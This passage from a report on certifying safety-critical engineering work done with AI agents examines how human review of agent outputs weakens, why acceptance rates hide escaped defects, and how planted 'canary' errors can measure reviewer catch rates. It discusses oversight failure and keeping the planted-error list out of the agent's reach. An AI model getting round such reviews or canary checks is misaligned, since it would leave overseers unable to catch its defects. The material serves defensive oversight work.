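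The study is good evidence that thinner review did not cause a sudden collapse in quality. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same code. But the study can't show that reviews were still finding defects. Reviewers help decide what gets merged, so lenient reviewing keeps the merge rate high. A reversal happens only after someone notices a problem and chooses to undo the change. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undetected defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

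An approval without a comment may also follow a careful reading. In certification, however, it leaves an auditor with nothing to examine.

This was one company, with unlimited AI budgets and no safety-critical product. The evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the review rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor, so a few very active people probably caused it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use.

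*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with an AI were closed without explicit review. Among these pull requests, those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and scrutinized less than those from core members. A certification team would want them scrutinized more, because someone who does not know the code is less likely to have caught the agent's mistakes.

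### How many defects get through?

If N is the number of items, d the share that are defective and c the share of defects that reviewers catch, the number that escape is

E = N × d × (1 − c)

Here are some invented cases:

| Items | Defective (2%) | Catch rate | Defects that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 98% | 4 |

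Suppose an agent has the same 2% defect rate as the people it replaced but lets a team produce ten times as much, and the extra load lowers the reviewers' catch rate from 80% to 60%. Twenty times as many defects would escape. To return to the original number, the reviewers would have to catch 98% of the defects. If they still caught only 60%, the agent would have to reduce its defect rate to 0.1%.

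The acceptance rate hardly changes. If reviewers reject only the items they find defects in, they accept 98.4% of the 1,000 items and 98.8% of the 10,000. A manager watching that rate would see a slight improvement while the number of escaped defects rose from 4 to 80.

### Checklists and measured effectiveness

The company's ordinary statistics therefore cannot show an authority that its reviewers are effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), a short position paper, compares two other ways to show this. It is about Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but the same choice arises for any rule that relies on human review.

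An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that oversight arrangements exist, such as whether the overseer has been told about automation bias and trained in the system's limitations, and whether there is a stop button. These checks are quick, and the results are easy to compare between companies.

In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while testers record whether the overseers detect wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override the decisions that should be overridden. This requires expertise in running such studies, and a result from one setting may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues also leave open how often to repeat the test, for example after an update to the AI or a change of staff.

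Uber could have satisfied many of the items on a checklist. It had an operator who could take control at any time, a ban on phones, cameras pointed at the operator, and training that covered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Testing what operators did, even just by watching a sample of the recordings, could have revealed the problem.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear result. That seems too lenient for ASIL D or level A work, because an oversight arrangement can clearly pass a checklist and still fail in practice. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement can count as compliant, since a company can always justify its choice afterwards. An applicant can guard against this by writing down the required catch rate before the test.

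### Planting errors

Planting errors among the agent's outputs can measure how well human reviewers, as well as automatic checkers, catch mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries and cite research on airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to test the screeners.

A perfect score has the same limit as the error-free samples described earlier. If a reviewer misses each error with probability p, the chance of finding all n planted errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the highest plausible miss rate, at 95% confidence, makes this chance 5%:

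p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 planted errors, p is about 14%. A reviewer who finds all 20 could still be missing one error in seven, which would let through 28 of the 200 defects in the earlier example. A reviewer who finds 18 of the 20 could be missing up to about 28%. To show a miss rate of 1% or less, the reviewer would have to find 299 planted errors without missing any.

A test of that size is hard to run realistically. If real errors occur in 2% of items, planting 299 at the same rate takes about 15,000 items. The team could plant them more densely, but people find errors more easily when errors are common, so the test would overstate how well the reviewers perform. Splitting the test among fifteen engineers, with 20 planted errors each, would give 300 results, but the 1% limit would then apply to the group's average, and one weak reviewer could still be well above it.

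The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, which is doubtful. The easiest error to plant is a local change, such as "less than" in place of "greater than". An agent's worst errors are often omissions or misreadings repeated from one document to the next, such as a requirement, function and test that all ignore reverse driving. Planting errors like these means removing a hazard from an analysis or making the same mistake in three documents.

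Researchers try to make their studies realistic. For the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), they planted faults in four short Python files and used feedback to choose code that participants would plausibly believe an LLM had written. But each review covered about 77 lines and lasted at most ten minutes, whereas an engineer can spend more than two hours on a failure analysis.

The best source of planted errors is probably a team's own records of mistakes the agent made on earlier projects, especially those that reviewers missed and a later test exposed. This collection will still lack errors that nobody has found. To check that the planted errors are realistic, the team can compare their catch rate with the rate for real errors that are discovered later. If reviewers caught 95% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones, the planted ones were too easy to catch.

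The test also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything will find every planted error. Someone outside the review has to keep the list of planted errors where neither the reviewers nor the agent can read it. It is safest to plant the errors in a separate copy of the work products, so that a forgotten one cannot end up in the aircraft or car.

### What an applicant could offer

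None of the aviation and automotive rules described earlier sets a minimum catch rate for human reviewers. An applicant who wants to show that its oversight works would have to go beyond them in several respects:

| Evidence | What it would contain | Do current rules ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer competence | Experience with this type of item, training in how the agent fails, and regular work without it | In general terms. ISO 26262 and the EU's Part 21 expect competent staff, and Article 26 of the AI Act does for high-risk systems. |
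| Workload limits | The most items and hours per reviewer per day, and what happens when the queue exceeds them | Not as a limit. Part 21 expects a design organisation to have enough staff. |
| Detection rates | Planted and real errors found and missed, with false alarms | No. A claim of TD1 under ISO 26262 needs high confidence in error detection, but no measured rate. |
| Rejected outputs and reasons | What reviewers sent back, why, and what the agent changed | In part. The standards require records of formal reviews, but not of drafts that an engineer discards earlier. |
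| Retesting after a model change | The same test repeated on the new model's output | Not for reviewers. The FAA circular asks for an impact analysis when a qualified tool changes. |

EASA comes closest to asking for such evidence in its September 2026 conference paper, which suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic. Workload limits and detection rates would help an applicant answer that question. American rules limit the duty hours of airline pilots, but an engineer may review safety requirements all day.

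Records of rejected outputs are hard to interpret alone. If reviewers send back 8% of an agent's drafts in January and 3% in June, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may be checking less carefully. Planting errors in some drafts helps show which. If reviewers still find as many of the planted errors in June, the agent has probably improved.

A new model calls for a new test even when it is better than the old one. Suppose it halves the defect rate from 2% to 1%, but the reviewers become less attentive because they seldom find anything, and their catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. With 1,000 items, four defects escape, as before. The new model may also make mistakes of a kind the reviewers have not learned to look for.

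Collecting this evidence has risks. Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. Engineers who expect to be judged by planted errors may look for those and neglect other errors, so it is better to report results for the team and use individual results only for training.

An applicant may also worry that a measured catch rate of 85% will look worse to an authority than a competitor's unmeasured reviews. The applicant can reduce this disadvantage by testing the same engineers on work that people wrote. If they catch 85% of the errors in both, the agent has not weakened their review. If they catch 85% of the errors in people's work but 65% in the agent's, the applicant has found a problem that it would not have seen in its review records.
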